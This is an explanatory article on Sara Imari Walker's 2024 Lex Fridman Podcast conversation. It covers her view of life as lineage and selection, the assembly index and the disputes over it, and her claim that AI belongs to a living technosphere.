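# Sara Imari Walker on the Lex Fridman Podcast: AI, alien life and assembly theory

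## What was the conversation, and what does Walker mean by life?

Sara Imari Walker is a theoretical physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University who studies how life began and how to recognize it on other worlds. She, the chemist Lee Cronin and others developed assembly theory, which measures how much selection it took to produce an object. Walker has also served as deputy director of her university's Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science and on the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems.

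On 13 June 2024 Lex Fridman released a conversation with Walker as episode 433 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Physics of Life, Time, Complexity, and Aliens*. It runs for just over three hours. Walker had been on the show twice before, in episode 198 and then with Cronin in episode 279, *Alien Debate*. Her book *Life as No One Knows It* was due on 6 August 2024, and Fridman took his first question from its opening pages.

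Most of the discussion of AI comes in about 24 minutes near the end. Walker's comments there make little sense without the account of life she gives in the first half hour, because she applies the word "life" to far more than animals, plants and microbes.

### The trouble with definitions

The book opens with the old dispute between vitalists and materialists. Vitalists held that something non-physical, perhaps a soul, animates living things and leaves them at death, while materialists see nothing special in the matter of a living body. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Walker described herself as about as physicalist as a person can be, yet she thinks the vitalists noticed something real. Life could be a property of matter that nobody yet knows how to measure.

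Her model for this is the history of how people explained motion. Aristotle thought that what things were made of determined how they moved, so solid things fell to the earth and airy things rose. Many centuries later, physicists set aside the material and looked at mass and acceleration, which let them describe cups and planets in the same way. Walker thinks the study of life is still at Aristotle's stage and lacks a way to treat information as something material. That is why she is impatient with definitions of life, which mostly list easily observed features such as eating, reproducing or having a boundary.

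Walker told Fridman that the standard definitions of life all run into counterexamples. Fire consumes fuel and spreads. Viruses reproduce, but only inside a host's cells. She recalled an essay in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined visitors from space who take cars for the dominant form of life on Earth because there are so many. The standard definitions include machines, which Sagan wanted to exclude.

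The definition of life Walker dislikes most is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Many astrobiologists use it, and Walker noted in *AI Is Life*, her 2023 essay in Noema, that a NASA working group first developed it. She took offense when someone once quoted her as agreeing with it. "I think every word in that definition is actually wrong," she told Fridman, and they went through its main terms.

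If "self-sustaining" is read strictly, a person does not qualify as alive, because people depend on societies. A society might qualify, and Walker found it paradoxical that societies could then count as more alive than their members. No organism sustains itself without an environment to draw on. This is a fair objection to the strict reading, but a defender of the definition could adopt a milder one, under which a cat is self-sustaining because it keeps itself going when it has food and air. Viruses and parasites were already awkward cases for the definition, and they remain so under the milder reading.

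The word "chemical" matters more for AI, because if life has to be chemical, no computer program can be part of it. Walker thinks people have confused where life started with what it is. In her account, chemistry was the first thing the universe built that had more possibilities than could ever exist. Her example, which she credits to Cronin, is Taxol, a cancer drug with a molecular weight of about 853. One molecule of every three-dimensional shape its formula allows would fill one and a half universes. Most possible molecules will therefore never exist, and which ones do depends on what existed before them. For Walker, life is the physics of that selection, which could also happen in any other large enough space of combinations. Language is one such space, because the 26 letters of the English alphabet allow an astronomical number of strings, and English speakers reuse a tiny share of them.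 She also listed mathematics and memes.

Someone who likes the NASA definition can still defend it, because language is a counterexample only if it counts as life, which is the point in dispute. Walker does have a reason to doubt that chemistry is special, but it is only as strong as her claim that selection works on sentences the way it works on molecules. Fridman guessed that Cronin, as a chemist, would keep chemistry in the definition by broadening the term to cover everything, and Walker conceded that he might.

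Walker objects to the phrase "Darwinian evolution" in NASA's definition of life because populations evolve over generations and individuals do not, yet most people want to call a single animal alive. By the standard theories, Fridman was not evolving as he sat there, though the bacteria in his gut perhaps were. When he suggested treating the population as the organism, Walker said, "That's fine too." This concedes a good deal, since the definition refers to a "system" and a population is one. Her objection is therefore much weaker against the definition itself than against people who apply it to individuals.

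### The lineage

Fridman had brought up the zombie-ant fungus, a parasite that infects ants. Walker said the infected ant is effectively dead but keeps walking because another organism is piloting it. This makes it unclear whether the living thing is the ant, the fungus or the pair. She concluded from such cases that "we have to get rid of the notion of an individual as being relevant."

Walker offered a different description in place of the definition, saying that "life is the process of how information structures matter over time and space", where "structures" is a verb. She uses "information" to mean, roughly, whatever has come down from the past and affects what can come into existence next. Genes are the obvious example, and Walker's essay gives another, the law of gravitation. People had to know that law before they could put a satellite into orbit. Newton needed geometry and clocks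 to find it, and those required organisms capable of abstract thought. This chain goes back to the first cells. A raven has a similar chain behind it, which includes dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers and wings.

Walker calls a chain of this kind, in which earlier objects make later ones possible, a lineage, and she treats the lineage rather than the individual as the unit of life. Lineages constantly exchange parts, so on Earth they form one web, about 3.8 billion years old. A particular ant or person is a brief instance of it. Death is useful in this picture because the turnover of individuals lets the process produce forms that would otherwise never have had room. She said that if anything has the potential to be immortal, it is the process.

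Other physicists have mostly studied life in terms of energy and disorder. Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, asked how living things keep their order when the second law of thermodynamics drives closed systems toward disorder. Many physicists still hope to find the answer in the physics of systems far from equilibrium. Walker doubts that entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, has much to do with the answer unless someone reformulates the concept entirely. An organism takes in energy from outside, so its order doesn't violate the second law. She wants to know why life generates so much order.

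To explain how a lineage starts, Walker returns to something close to a term she had rejected. Life can begin, she told Fridman, only if "a structure that emerges can reinforce its own existence" against the randomness of chemistry. The textbook version is a loop in which A makes B, B makes C and C makes A, an idea she credits to the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. She finds his theory brittle because it has to assume from the start that A makes B. She prefers an example from Cronin's laboratory, where small clusters of the metal molybdenum assemble in a few stages into a very large ring. The ring then acts as a template for the smaller pieces, and the system keeps producing itself, even though the same atoms could have made an enormous number of other things.

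That is the same idea as self-sustenance, applied to a network of molecules. Walker is therefore closer to the NASA group on "self-sustaining" than her anger suggests, and their main disagreement is over the word "chemical".

### Large in time

Living things are among the biggest structures in the universe, Walker said, but "they are not big in space. They're big in time."

Walker told Fridman that by time she means causal structure, which is everything that had to come into existence, in order, before an object could. This is different from age. A hydrogen atom in a glass of water has a nucleus more than 13 billion years old, far older than the person drinking, but very little had to happen before it could form. She asked listeners to imagine the whole history of the universe that leads up to a person, and then to think of that history as the person. She thinks people do not see one another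 this way because human perception evolved to pick out things in space and overlook time.

Two people are close together in this structure because they share nearly all of their history and diverged only recently. Walker suggested that this is why they can understand each other at all. Other species branched off earlier. Walker said that this much is phylogeny, the ordinary family tree of organisms, but she extends the tree to everything organisms have made and treats an object's accumulated history as part of its physics. By this measure, the largest known thing in time is what she calls the technosphere, the global integration of life and technology on Earth.

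She also thinks a thing can be "alive in some dimensions and not in others", because some of its features take a great deal of history to produce and others hardly any. The water in a person's blood could have formed on a dead planet, but the hemoglobin could not have, at least not in any quantity. On this view, being alive is a matter of degree and depends on which feature one looks at.

Probably nobody would dispute that a dog has more prerequisites than a raindrop. Walker makes the more contentious claim that this difference is a physical property of the dog, comparable to mass, which an instrument could in principle measure without any knowledge of where the dog came from. If no such measurement works, "large in time" is just a vivid way of saying that some things have long histories. Walker and Cronin try to provide the measurement with assembly theory.

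### "Life" and "alive"

In the Noema essay, Walker distinguishes "life" from being "alive" so that her broad notion of life can still separate a cat from a pencil. "Life" covers every object that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection, including pencils and satellites. Being "alive" is narrower and means "the active implementation of the dynamics of evolution and selection". Her example is a dead cat, which counts as life because it could not exist on a planet without a long evolutionary history, but is no longer alive.

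The living cat is the harder case for Walker's test. She objected to the NASA definition because individuals do not evolve, but if so, a single cat does not seem to be implementing the dynamics of evolution either, and it should fail her test for being alive. Her answer depends on assembly theory, in which evolution means something much broader than change in a population. When Fridman asked whether an individual can evolve in that sense, she said yes: "you're constructing yourself all the time." A reader who rejects this broader sense of evolution has no clear account of why the living cat passes and the dead one fails.

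Walker did not keep to the distinction between "life" and "alive" in conversation either. She told Fridman that language is "alive, or at least life", and when he pressed her she weakened this to "Life maybe. Maybe not alive", adding that she did not know where she stood and had been thinking about it lately. In the essay's terms, language counts as life because it exists only through a long history of selection. Whether it is also alive depends on what does the selecting, which Walker did not settle. If people choose which words and phrases survive, then the people are alive and language is something they make. But there is a case for calling language alive if the stock of existing language itself does much to determine what people can say next.

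Walker also describes life as a class of objects in the essay but as a process on the podcast, which is closer to what the essay calls being alive. She is open about using words this way, and warns lecture audiences that she will use one word "in probably six different ways". She defends the habit by saying that new ideas have to be expressed in old words. But it makes a sentence such as "technology is life" ambiguous. In the essay's sense, it means that technology would not exist without a history of evolution and selection, which few people would deny, whereas calling technology alive is a much bolder claim.

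### Listeners' reactions

Listeners have written little about what they thought of the episode. In November 2024, a Goodreads reviewer of Walker's book praised her work and said they had discovered her through Fridman's podcast, but didn't name an episode. An online library has posted a selection of Walker's lines from this conversation without comment.

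## What does assembly theory measure, and how well has it held up?

Assembly theory measures the history behind an object with two quantities. The copy number is the number of identical copies of the object observed. The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused.

### Counting steps and copies

The word ABRACADABRA shows how the count works, with letters as the basic parts. Adding its eleven letters one at a time takes ten joins, but reusing a part already built takes fewer. Three joins produce ABRA, and three more add C, A and D to make ABRACAD. The seventh join attaches a second copy of ABRA, so the assembly index is seven.

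A high index proves little on its own. Eleven letters drawn at random will usually have an index of ten, higher than ABRACADABRA's, because they seldom contain a repeated sequence that could be reused. In an earlier Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Transcript for Lee Cronin*, Cronin said that extreme randomness and extreme complexity look the same until you find copies. If the same eleven letters appear on fifty slips of paper, something is copying them.

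Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, combined the two quantities into one equation in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Nature, 2023).

A = Σ e^(a_i) (n_i − 1)/N_T

A is the "assembly" of a collection of objects, defined as the total amount of selection needed to produce it. For each kind of object i, a_i is the assembly index and n_i is the copy number. N_T is the total number of objects in the collection, e is Euler's number (about 2.718), and Σ adds up the results for every kind of object. Because the index is an exponent, each extra step multiplies an object's contribution by about 2.7, while extra copies raise it only in proportion to their number.

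Subtracting 1 from the copy number removes anything that occurs once. In a collection of 100 objects, the contributions work out like this:

| Assembly index | Copies | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | 50 | 537 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 32,690 |

Cronin told Fridman that the subtraction is there because a single object could be a random one-off. The formula has since changed slightly. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) and *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) leave single objects out of the sum, so they still contribute nothing, and use the full copy number for the rest. In the version from Rutter and colleagues, who work with Cronin, two copies with an index of seven contribute 22 instead of 11.

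### Why copies point to selection

The number of things that could be built next grows enormously with every step. An undirected process might produce one complicated object by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce the same one again. Slocombe and Walker (2024) conjecture in *Measuring Molecular Complexity* that each added step makes a molecule exponentially less likely to form without life. Organisms can make very unlikely molecules in large numbers because their cells use enzymes and keep making those enzymes.

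Walker uses "selection" to mean whatever favors some possible objects over others in this way. To illustrate what gets left out, she mentioned a website that generates photographs of people who do not exist. She thinks the main struggle for existence is between the things that exist and the far larger number that never will.

The assembly index counts only the shortest route, so Fridman asked what would happen if an object took "the long way home". Walker replied, "The long way doesn't exist." She argued that the space of possible objects grows exponentially with the index, as does the typical path to any one of them, so a process that wandered toward a complex object would almost never reach it. The objects that do form are closely related to things that already exist, and they form by something near the shortest path.

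Detecting life does not require a claim that strong. The shortest path is a minimum, so a high index is informative even if the real path was much longer. The difference matters more for Walker's idea that objects are large in time, because the minimum can fall far short of the actual history. Taxol, the cancer drug she uses as an example, has a shortest path of roughly 30 steps, but that count leaves out the very long evolution of the enzymes yew trees use to make it. Cronin conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that real objects do not always take the shortest path, for instance when a system has to make two things at once and compromises between them, though he called his account of this "very hand wavy".

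### Where the number 15 comes from

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, looked for a value of the index that separates life from everything else. They first modeled molecules forming at random, where some reactions could be thousands of times more likely than others. Once the index reached 15 to 20, the chance of producing a particular molecule fell to about one in 10^23. That is roughly one molecule in a mole (12 grams, in the case of carbon), which no instrument could detect.

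They then needed to measure the index in real samples, and used a tandem mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, breaks selected ones apart and weighs the pieces. A molecule with little internal repetition should break into more kinds of pieces, which appear as more peaks in the readout. The team tested this on more than 100 molecules whose index they had already calculated, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the number of peaks and the index. The instrument could therefore be used to estimate the index of a molecule of unknown structure.

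The samples from living things included *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, Taxol, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. For comparison, the team tested coal, burned yeast, four kinds of rock and several laboratory mixtures, including the products of a spark-discharge experiment that imitates chemistry on the early Earth. They also analyzed four samples without knowing what they were: a piece of the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay, and two samples of biological material, one about 30,000 years old and the other about 14 million.

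Only samples from living things gave estimates above about 15. The method detected biological molecules even in the 14-million-year-old material, but it missed the bay sediment and some of the whisky. These misses don't count against the theory, because organisms also make plenty of simple molecules, so a low index doesn't show whether a sample came from life. The theory claims only that molecules with a high index, found in abundance, come from life or technology. That claim therefore depends heavily on the non-living samples, and there were few of them.

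On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Walker said the threshold is "15 or so for the experimental data" but is "not a universal number." She expects it to differ for each "assembly space", a set of basic parts and the permitted ways to join them. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) treats this dependence on the physical material as the most important difference between assembly theory and the measures of complexity used in computer science.

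Her caveat means that much work remains outside chemistry. Sharma and colleagues expect the theory to extend to languages, images, computer programs and memes, but researchers would have to define the parts and find the threshold in each case. Cronin's laboratory has tried it on emojis, where the result changes with the resolution of the picture. ABRACADABRA has an index of seven only if letters are the parts, and there is no experimental threshold for words to compare it with.

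### Minerals above the line

The most direct challenge came from the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who looked for complicated molecules that no organism had made. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), Hazen, Burns and colleagues calculated the index for clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that form in solution and later become part of mineral crystals. Many have a lower index than their size suggests. A cluster in tourmaline has more than 100 bonds but an index of only 14, because it repeats one unit three times. Clusters in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite, had indices of 20 and 21.

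There are two published ways of calculating the index, and the stricter one lowers the values for both of those minerals to 18. Marshall and colleagues used the looser method to set the threshold at 15, so the equivalent threshold under the stricter method is probably 13 or 14. Both minerals exceed the threshold under either method. Hazen and colleagues concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

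In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues objected that Hazen's team had calculated its values rather than measuring them. They argued that these clusters keep forming different groupings with the ions around them in solution, so nobody can count identical copies. They also said that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and that minerals would need their own threshold.

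In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) pointed out that they had used the assembly theorists' own calculator and that Walker had tutored them by email. They said that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimeter across imply at least a billion copies. If the theory covers only organic molecules, it cannot be the sole test for life of an unknown kind.

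Hazen has the stronger case on whether there is a general threshold. Marshall and colleagues had written that their method could reveal living systems "irrespective of their elemental composition", and Walker gives up much of that breadth in her reply. Her complaint about unstable clusters also fits badly with her interview, because the self-producing molybdenum ring she described to Fridman as her model for the origin of life belongs to the same broad family of metal-oxide clusters.

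Hazen's case has a weak point too. His team's first paper cites ilmajokite as a mineral that forms without biological influence, but the reply accepts that it is one of the minerals that exist because of oxygen from photosynthesis. The team answers that microbes played no part in growing the crystals, and that a lifeless planet could have similar oxygen-rich conditions. A measured index for the clusters would settle the question, but nobody in the exchange reported one.

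The two sides agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hazen and colleagues found no mineral cluster with an assembly index above about 25, while some biological molecules have far higher ones. They take this as support for the theory's core idea that chemistry without life can only reach a limited assembly index.

More recent work has tried to make the index easier to measure. Rutter and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate it from the simpler spectra that instruments on proposed missions to Titan and Europa would collect. They still cite a threshold of about 15, which their method does not test against a wider range of lifeless chemistry. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* (2026) reasonably argues that complex molecules are ambiguous evidence of life without knowledge of the local geology, because lifeless chemistry can produce complex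 mixtures and laboratory procedures can distort them.

### Is the index just data compression?

A program that compresses files looks for repeated stretches, stores each one once and refers back to it later. The assembly index is calculated in a very similar way, by reusing pieces such as ABRA. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024), from a group around Hector Zenil of King's College London, argues that the two methods are fundamentally the same. LZ, or Lempel–Ziv, is a family of compression methods. Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. By this argument, the index roughly estimates a quantity that computer scientists have studied for decades, and researchers had already used that older theory to classify chemical compounds and look for signs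 of life.

The group continued this criticism in other papers. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) claims that the theory adds nothing to Shannon entropy, a measure of information based on how often each symbol occurs. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024), by Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, criticizes how the theory's developers classify molecules as signs of life.

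Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, answered with counterexamples in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025). The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same Shannon entropy. The first has an assembly index of 4 and the second has an index of 5, because only the first contains a pair (zb) that can be reused to save a join. The paper also compares the index with one Lempel–Ziv compression method on a string of a single repeated letter. Each join can double the string's length, so 1,024 letters take 10 joins, whereas the compression method needs about 45 steps.

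Their best example is the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can print them, so the sequence has low algorithmic complexity. But a polymer that spelled out the same digits would be about as hard to assemble as a random one, because before life there were no computers to run the program. This is a good reason to prefer the assembly index to algorithmic complexity as a guide to what lifeless chemistry can do.

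Kempes and colleagues added a more general proof. They argued that finding the index is "NP-complete", meaning that no fast way to do it is known, while the usual compression methods run quickly. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to prove NP-completeness broke the theory's own rules by fixing the permitted joining steps in advance. If that criticism applies to the proof by Kempes and colleagues, their general argument fails, but their counterexamples are unaffected.

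They do concede that the index could be equivalent to some slower, optimal form of compression. Zenil's group is therefore wrong that the index is identical to the common compression methods, but could be right that it is related to them. The theory's developers had already noted an analogy with Kolmogorov complexity in *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces*. For anyone looking for life, the practical test is whether the index sorts samples better than ordinary compression does. Kempes and colleagues predict that it will make fewer errors because it has a physical basis.

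### Selection without function

The Nature paper angered many evolutionary biologists, starting with its title. Walker told Fridman that she coped by thinking of the fashion designer Alexander McQueen, whose early shows horrified people before his work became popular. She blamed part of the reaction on using familiar words in a new way.

The most useful critique of assembly theory is Johannes Jaeger's *Assembly Theory* (2024). Jaeger, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Vienna, finds the theory "intriguing and worth considering" and thinks many of its critics did not read the paper they were criticizing. But he argues that it detects only bias, meaning that some objects are more common than random assembly would predict. Natural selection causes bias, but so do chance events in small populations, energy barriers that slow some reactions more than others, and the kind of self-organization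 that produces hurricanes and candle flames. The equation does not distinguish between these causes or account for what an object is for.

Sharma and colleagues largely admit the last point, writing that they do not model the functional differences on which selection might act. Cronin told Fridman that they should perhaps have put "non-biological" before "selection" and "evolution". Kempes and colleagues later defined selection broadly enough to include simple differences in reaction rates, which Jaeger had listed among the things that are not selection.

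With the word defined that way, Jaeger and the assembly theorists hardly disagree about the facts. But evidence of "selection" is then no longer evidence of anything close to life. Walker's case for life has to rest on a threshold, and experiments support one only in organic chemistry. The paper's title also promises an explanation of evolution, and Jaeger is right that the theory does not supply one. He values its picture of evolution, in which the range of possible next steps keeps growing as new things appear.

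### Aliens and the origin of life

Walker told Fridman that she had gone back and forth throughout her career on whether life began gradually, and had now decided that "life snaps into existence." In her account, a lot of random exploration comes first, and then the possibilities collapse quickly onto a structure that keeps itself going. She also believes that life is still originating on Earth, in new spaces such as language, so the abruptness applies to each new beginning rather than to a single date.

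Part of her case comes from molecules that, like hands, have distinct left and right forms. Life uses only left-handed amino acids in its proteins, and nobody has adequately explained why. Walker said that among molecules with fewer than about 7 to 11 atoms, not counting hydrogen, almost none has a mirror-image twin, while almost all larger ones do. Her laboratory's work suggests that life begins at around this size. The pattern is a sharp change as molecules get larger, but the change from chemistry to life could still have taken a very long time. The threshold of 15 has the same limitation, since Marshall and colleagues did not observe any chemistry becoming alive.

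She was also fairly confident that first contact with alien life will happen in a laboratory experiment on the origin of life. Nobody knows how likely life is to start, so nobody can say how common it should be elsewhere, and she regards finding aliens and explaining life's origin as the same problem. She introduced this as the "more grounded" part of the discussion, though it is a prediction about experiments that have not yet succeeded. She also continues to work on the search in space, including planning for NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory.

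Walker was much more tentative about the "great perceptual filter", a variation on the great filter, which is the idea that we see no aliens because civilizations tend to destroy themselves. She suggested that they might instead lose the ability to perceive one another. As a planet accumulates history, its inhabitants build more and more of their world in abstract and virtual forms, and may eventually close themselves off from everything outside it. When Fridman doubted that this follows, she replied, "I'm not sure I'm agreeing with what I say." Asked whether such a filter exists, she answered, "I hope not, but yeah, I worry about it." She was even less committed to the idea that advanced technologies might look like black holes, which she said she had once believed.

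Walker's one concrete analogy for the filter is that people lived among microbes for most of history without knowing it. That example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because people eventually built microscopes. One of her students is working on a more hopeful model, in which aliens signal like fireflies, flashing in a pattern chosen to stand out from nearby pulsars. Walker didn't know whether it would work.

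## In what sense did she call AI alive or intelligent?

Walker regards an AI system as part of the technosphere, the combined system of life and technology on Earth, rather than as a living thing on its own. She has called the technosphere the most alive thing on the planet. When Lex Fridman asked her on his podcast why technology should count as life at all, she answered that it is creative and belongs to the lineage that began with the first cells. She added that technology is creative "with us, obviously," and not independently of us.

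### Technology before people

In the Noema essay, Walker defines technology as applied knowledge that makes possible what would otherwise be impossible. She uses "knowledge" to mean any information that selection has built up over time, so technology could exist before people. Her definition includes wings and the protein complexes that capture light in photosynthesis, through which bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago. In August 2025 she told the podcaster Spencer Bailey, in *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*, that one of the earliest technologies would be something like the ribosome, the molecule in every cell that translates genetic information into proteins.

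She places AI at the recent end of this history. Cells that respond to light came first, then eyes, then microscopes and telescopes, and people now use algorithms to interpret more data than they could examine on their own.

One objection is that people design technology on purpose, whereas nobody designed a bird's wing. Walker replies that human choices are a more efficient and better directed kind of selection, and may differ from natural selection only in degree. Her reply accounts well for the trial and error in engineering but less well for foresight, because an engineer can reject a bridge on paper, while evolution cannot test an animal without growing one. Walker can fairly say that evolution produced the engineer's foresight, but that doesn't make the two processes alike.

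Walker told Fridman that she gets upset when people speak of AI as a species. The technosphere is "both human and technological", she said, and technologies operate at the level of societies rather than individual people. People easily accept that they and their cells are alive, but they seldom call their society alive. She thinks a theory of life has to cover all these scales.

### A new origin of life

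Walker also told Fridman that an origin of life is "happening again right now on this planet". When geochemistry first turned into biology, she said, the change spanned everything from molecules to planetary cycles. She sees a similarly broad change today, from individual people up to the internet.

Her essay puts this in more conventional terms. The evolutionary biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith observed that the major transitions in evolution came with new ways of storing and passing on information. Walker suggests that "thinking" technologies may be the next such transition. Large language models are one of her examples of planetary-scale computation, because they are trained on language from all over the world.

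On the podcast she took the idea much further, saying that a technosphere could reproduce, as the first cell did when it divided, by working out how life begins and starting it on another planet. In an earlier episode, from 2021, she had given a more practical version, arguing that settling Mars would mean making the planet, including its geochemistry, more like Earth.

"Origin" is a strange word to use here. When Fridman asked whether life on two planets would still be one organism, Walker said it would be "the same causal chain". She later told Bailey that by "alien" she means life with a separate origin, and that nothing known on Earth qualifies. AI must therefore be a new stage of the old lineage, closer to a major transition than to the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, which had no earlier life to build on.

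It is hard to say whether this is even a major transition, since Walker argues by analogy with earlier ones. In *From Biosphere To Technosphere*, Noema editor Nathan Gardels compares her idea with the "noosphere" of the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a sphere of reason that would form as communication technology linked human minds. Gardels takes the resemblance as a sign that Walker is "onto something big". It shows that the idea appeals to people, but both versions are still speculative.

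### A genetic system, a crystal and a box

Fridman asked whether today's language models could show qualities of life, consciousness or intelligence. "I think they already do," Walker said, "but not in the way I hear popularly discussed." She called them signatures of intelligence and part of an ecosystem of intelligent systems. She doubted that any single model has all the properties people ascribe to it.

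Her explanation starts with language, which she considers a very large structure in time, spread across many human brains and always changing. Writing and books preserved pieces of it, and both alarmed people when they were new, writing because it seemed to let the dead speak. She thinks a language model preserves the way language moves from one expression to the next, which books could not do. It can therefore produce a suitable reply to a sentence nobody has written before.

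This is why she called language models "the genetic system for language in some sense". The first genes probably stored little information, and stored it messily, while complex cells have an elaborate genetic system that they can read and write. She sees the step from books to language models as a similar improvement. The comparison works well for reading, because a cell uses different genes in different conditions, much as a model draws on different parts of its training for different questions. But a genome also helps build the cell that reads it, whereas a language model doesn't build the computers it runs on, and in ordinary use it doesn't rewrite what it learned in training.

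Walker said that talking to a language model is talking to a "crystallization of human language", though a highly dynamic one. Fridman thought that crystallization implied a limit on what the model could do. She replied that she had chosen the word deliberately, because each model is a crystal of the language that existed when its developers trained it, while people keep improving the technology. Earlier in the conversation, she had praised Schrödinger for predicting that genetic material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose structure is orderly but irregular enough to carry a lot of information. She did not connect the two remarks, but an aperiodic crystal would suit her comparison better than a diamond, whose atoms repeat one simple pattern.

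When Fridman suggested that a model archives a slice of humanity's collective intelligence, Walker agreed, saying, "We've actually put collective intelligence in a box." This is her clearest statement of why she won't treat a model as an individual mind. On this view, its abilities come from the society that produced its training data. But a person also learns language and most of what they know from other people, and nobody concludes that the person's intelligence belongs only to society.

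### Agents, memory and retraining

Walker's crystal is still a good description of a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. These normally stay fixed while people use the model. But many models now run as agents, with software that lets them run code or search the web and use the results to choose their next step. Many of these agents also keep notes from earlier sessions and consult them later, so what they do depends partly on things that happened after training.

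Training has changed too. Developers still start with huge amounts of human text, but then they have models attempt problems, and they reinforce the attempts that work. A model that learned to program partly by running its own programs isn't purely a crystal of human language.

Frequent retraining is less of a problem for Walker, who told Fridman that "we're iterating with the technology and evolving it." Each new version builds on the methods, data and mistakes of earlier ones, so a series of models is a lineage in her sense. She has always been more interested in lineages than in single objects.

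Memory is the hardest of these changes to reconcile with her view. Walker told Fridman that "time is what defines us as individuals", meaning that people are distinct because their histories have diverged. Two copies of the same model that keep different notes for a year have also diverged, if only slightly. By her reasoning, they have begun to be individuals, which makes it harder to insist that everything interesting about them belongs to the larger system.

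### Intelligence and consciousness

Walker's account of intelligence also depends on history. She argues that an object that took a great deal of selection to produce can do more selecting of its own. She called such objects "selecting agents in the universe", because they affect which of many possible futures comes about. She likewise locates free will in choices that unfold over time. For example, she could not be in Britain while she was talking to Fridman, but she could plan to be there the next day.

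An AI agent that works through a long task seems to meet this description. It is the product of a great deal of selection, and it chooses among steps that lead to different results. But a smartphone also has a very long history, and it chooses almost nothing. So an object must need more than its history to become a selecting agent, and Walker did not say what. She did tell Fridman that language models have helped some people see that "language is not the only thing required" and that something lies underneath it, which may be the start of an answer.

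Her account of consciousness is more speculative. She thinks people have experiences because they are very deep in time, with an enormous history packed into a small body. Their experiences are private because each person is a separate thread of that history. Fridman pointed out that such separateness could exist before bacteria did. Walker said that depth matters too, and that there may be a horizon beyond which an object has an inner space that no longer feels physical, though she added, "I don't know how to articulate this yet."

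If depth in time were enough for consciousness, the technosphere should be the most conscious thing on Earth, since Walker considers it the largest known object in time, and a smartphone should have some consciousness too. She may accept this, but nobody can use her idea to decide whether a language model has experiences without a way to locate the horizon.

When Fridman asked whether AI systems would become conscious or convince people that they were, she said that some people were already convinced and that some would have romantic relationships with AI. She said that settling the matter requires a testable theory of when something is conscious, "and we don't have one right now." Her own idea about depth in time does not yet meet that standard. She was confident that a formal test is possible, but moments later she allowed that consciousness might lie outside science.

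### What the word "life" leaves open

The essay uses "life" for everything that only evolution and selection can produce, which includes both chatbots and pencils. Calling a system alive in this sense doesn't show whether it has goals, whether it feels anything or how people should treat it.

Walker told Bailey that an iPhone found on Mars would be "definitely a biosignature", because nobody would think Martian geology had made it. A language model found on another planet would be equally good evidence that life had existed there. This is a sensible way to search for aliens, but it only addresses whether life produced the object, while most people who ask whether AI is alive want to know about the AI itself.

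Walker's narrower word, "alive", means actively carrying out evolution and selection, and whether it applies to AI depends on what one examines. A stored copy of a model that nobody runs resembles the dead cat in her essay. Training is a kind of selection, because it favors some versions of the model over others. A model in use picks each word from many possible ones, which also counts if selection is as broad as Walker makes it. If selection has to involve reproduction and inheritance, the best candidate is the whole system of companies, users and successive models, which fits what she says about the technosphere.

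She has not offered a measurement that would settle this. The threshold of about 15 steps comes from organic molecules, and she gave Fridman no assembly index or threshold for software. Having one probably would not help. Suppose a million computers each hold two files of the same size, one containing a trained language model and the other random numbers. Both files have an enormous copy number, and the random one probably has at least as high an assembly index. The theory would correctly indicate that something is copying the files, but it would not distinguish the language model from the random numbers.

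Walker's claim that AI is life therefore rests on descent. In her San Francisco talk *An Informational Theory of Life*, Walker (2025) summed up the principle as "We are our history." Few people would dispute ChatGPT's ancestry, but people disagree about whether that makes it the same sort of thing as they are.

Johannes Jaeger, the evolutionary biologist who criticized assembly theory for ignoring function, argues that algorithms are not agents. An organism must constantly build and repair itself to keep existing, which gives it goals of its own, while an algorithm works on problems that people set for it. Walker partly agrees, since she says that technology is creative only together with people. But Jaeger's argument starts from the individual organism, the unit she wants to abandon.

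AI agents make Jaeger's distinction less clear-cut because they break a task into smaller goals and take steps that nobody specified. They still fail his test because they don't maintain the machines they run on, and that is a real difference between them and a bacterium. The difference matters a good deal for judging whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, but much less for predicting what the system will do.

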